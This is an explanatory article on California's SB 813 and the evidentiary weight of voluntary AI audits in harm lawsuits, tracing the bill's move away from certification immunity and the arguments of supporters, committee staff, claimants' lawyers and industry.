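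### What an audit is worth in court under SB 813

California's SB 813, which will also create the state's voluntary tier of AI auditors, makes an audit under its standards relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm. Failing to meet one of those standards does not by itself create liability, according to the text on GovBuddy.

The first version of the bill, from March 2025, would have given companies far more protection. A certificate from a private organisation would have been a complete defence to claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The bill's author then agreed to replace this with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which a claimant could rebut with evidence. By July 2026 the bill contained no such presumption, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)*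 (2026), and legislators added the present clause before the final vote.

Supporters of legal protection want to give companies a reason to undergo voluntary audits. A developer that pays for a demanding audit and gives outsiders damaging information takes on a legal risk that a more secretive developer avoids. A group of academics and other experts who backed the original bill also argued that independent specialists could update safety standards faster than government agencies can. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, had an interest in the outcome because it hoped to become a certifier.

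The staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee objected that immunity would remove the reason to keep looking for dangers after certification. In their example, a company notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but still sends its cars onto the road. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could not have sued the company or the developer. The staff also warned that certifiers competing for clients would have a motive to lower their standards. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent claimants, argued that courts can already consider whether a company followed good safety practice, so a certificate needs no special legal force.

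The enacted clause largely follows this last argument. A law firm's commentary on Mondaq says the clause's exact meaning is unclear but that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The Business Software Alliance's *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) criticizes the law for not specifying who "identifies" a standard or how. This industry group, whose members include OpenAI, also fears that companies will feel compelled to buy audits for use in court. It wanted the law to state that the absence of an audit can't by itself establish negligence.

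The clause could also help claimants, because it makes an audit relevant whatever its result. If an auditor had warned the pharmacy assistant's provider in January that nobody had tested questions about children, the family could use the report as strong evidence that the provider foresaw the danger. But a favourable audit of the assistant as a tool for pharmacists should count for very little once the provider has opened it to parents.

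Legislators who want to reward audits more generously could limit punitive damages, which would still leave injured people with full compensation. The reward could be large, since punitive damages made up $200 million of the $243 million awarded in *Benavides*. A developer would qualify only if the audit had covered the system and use that caused the harm, the auditor had received everything they asked for, and the developer had acted on the findings.
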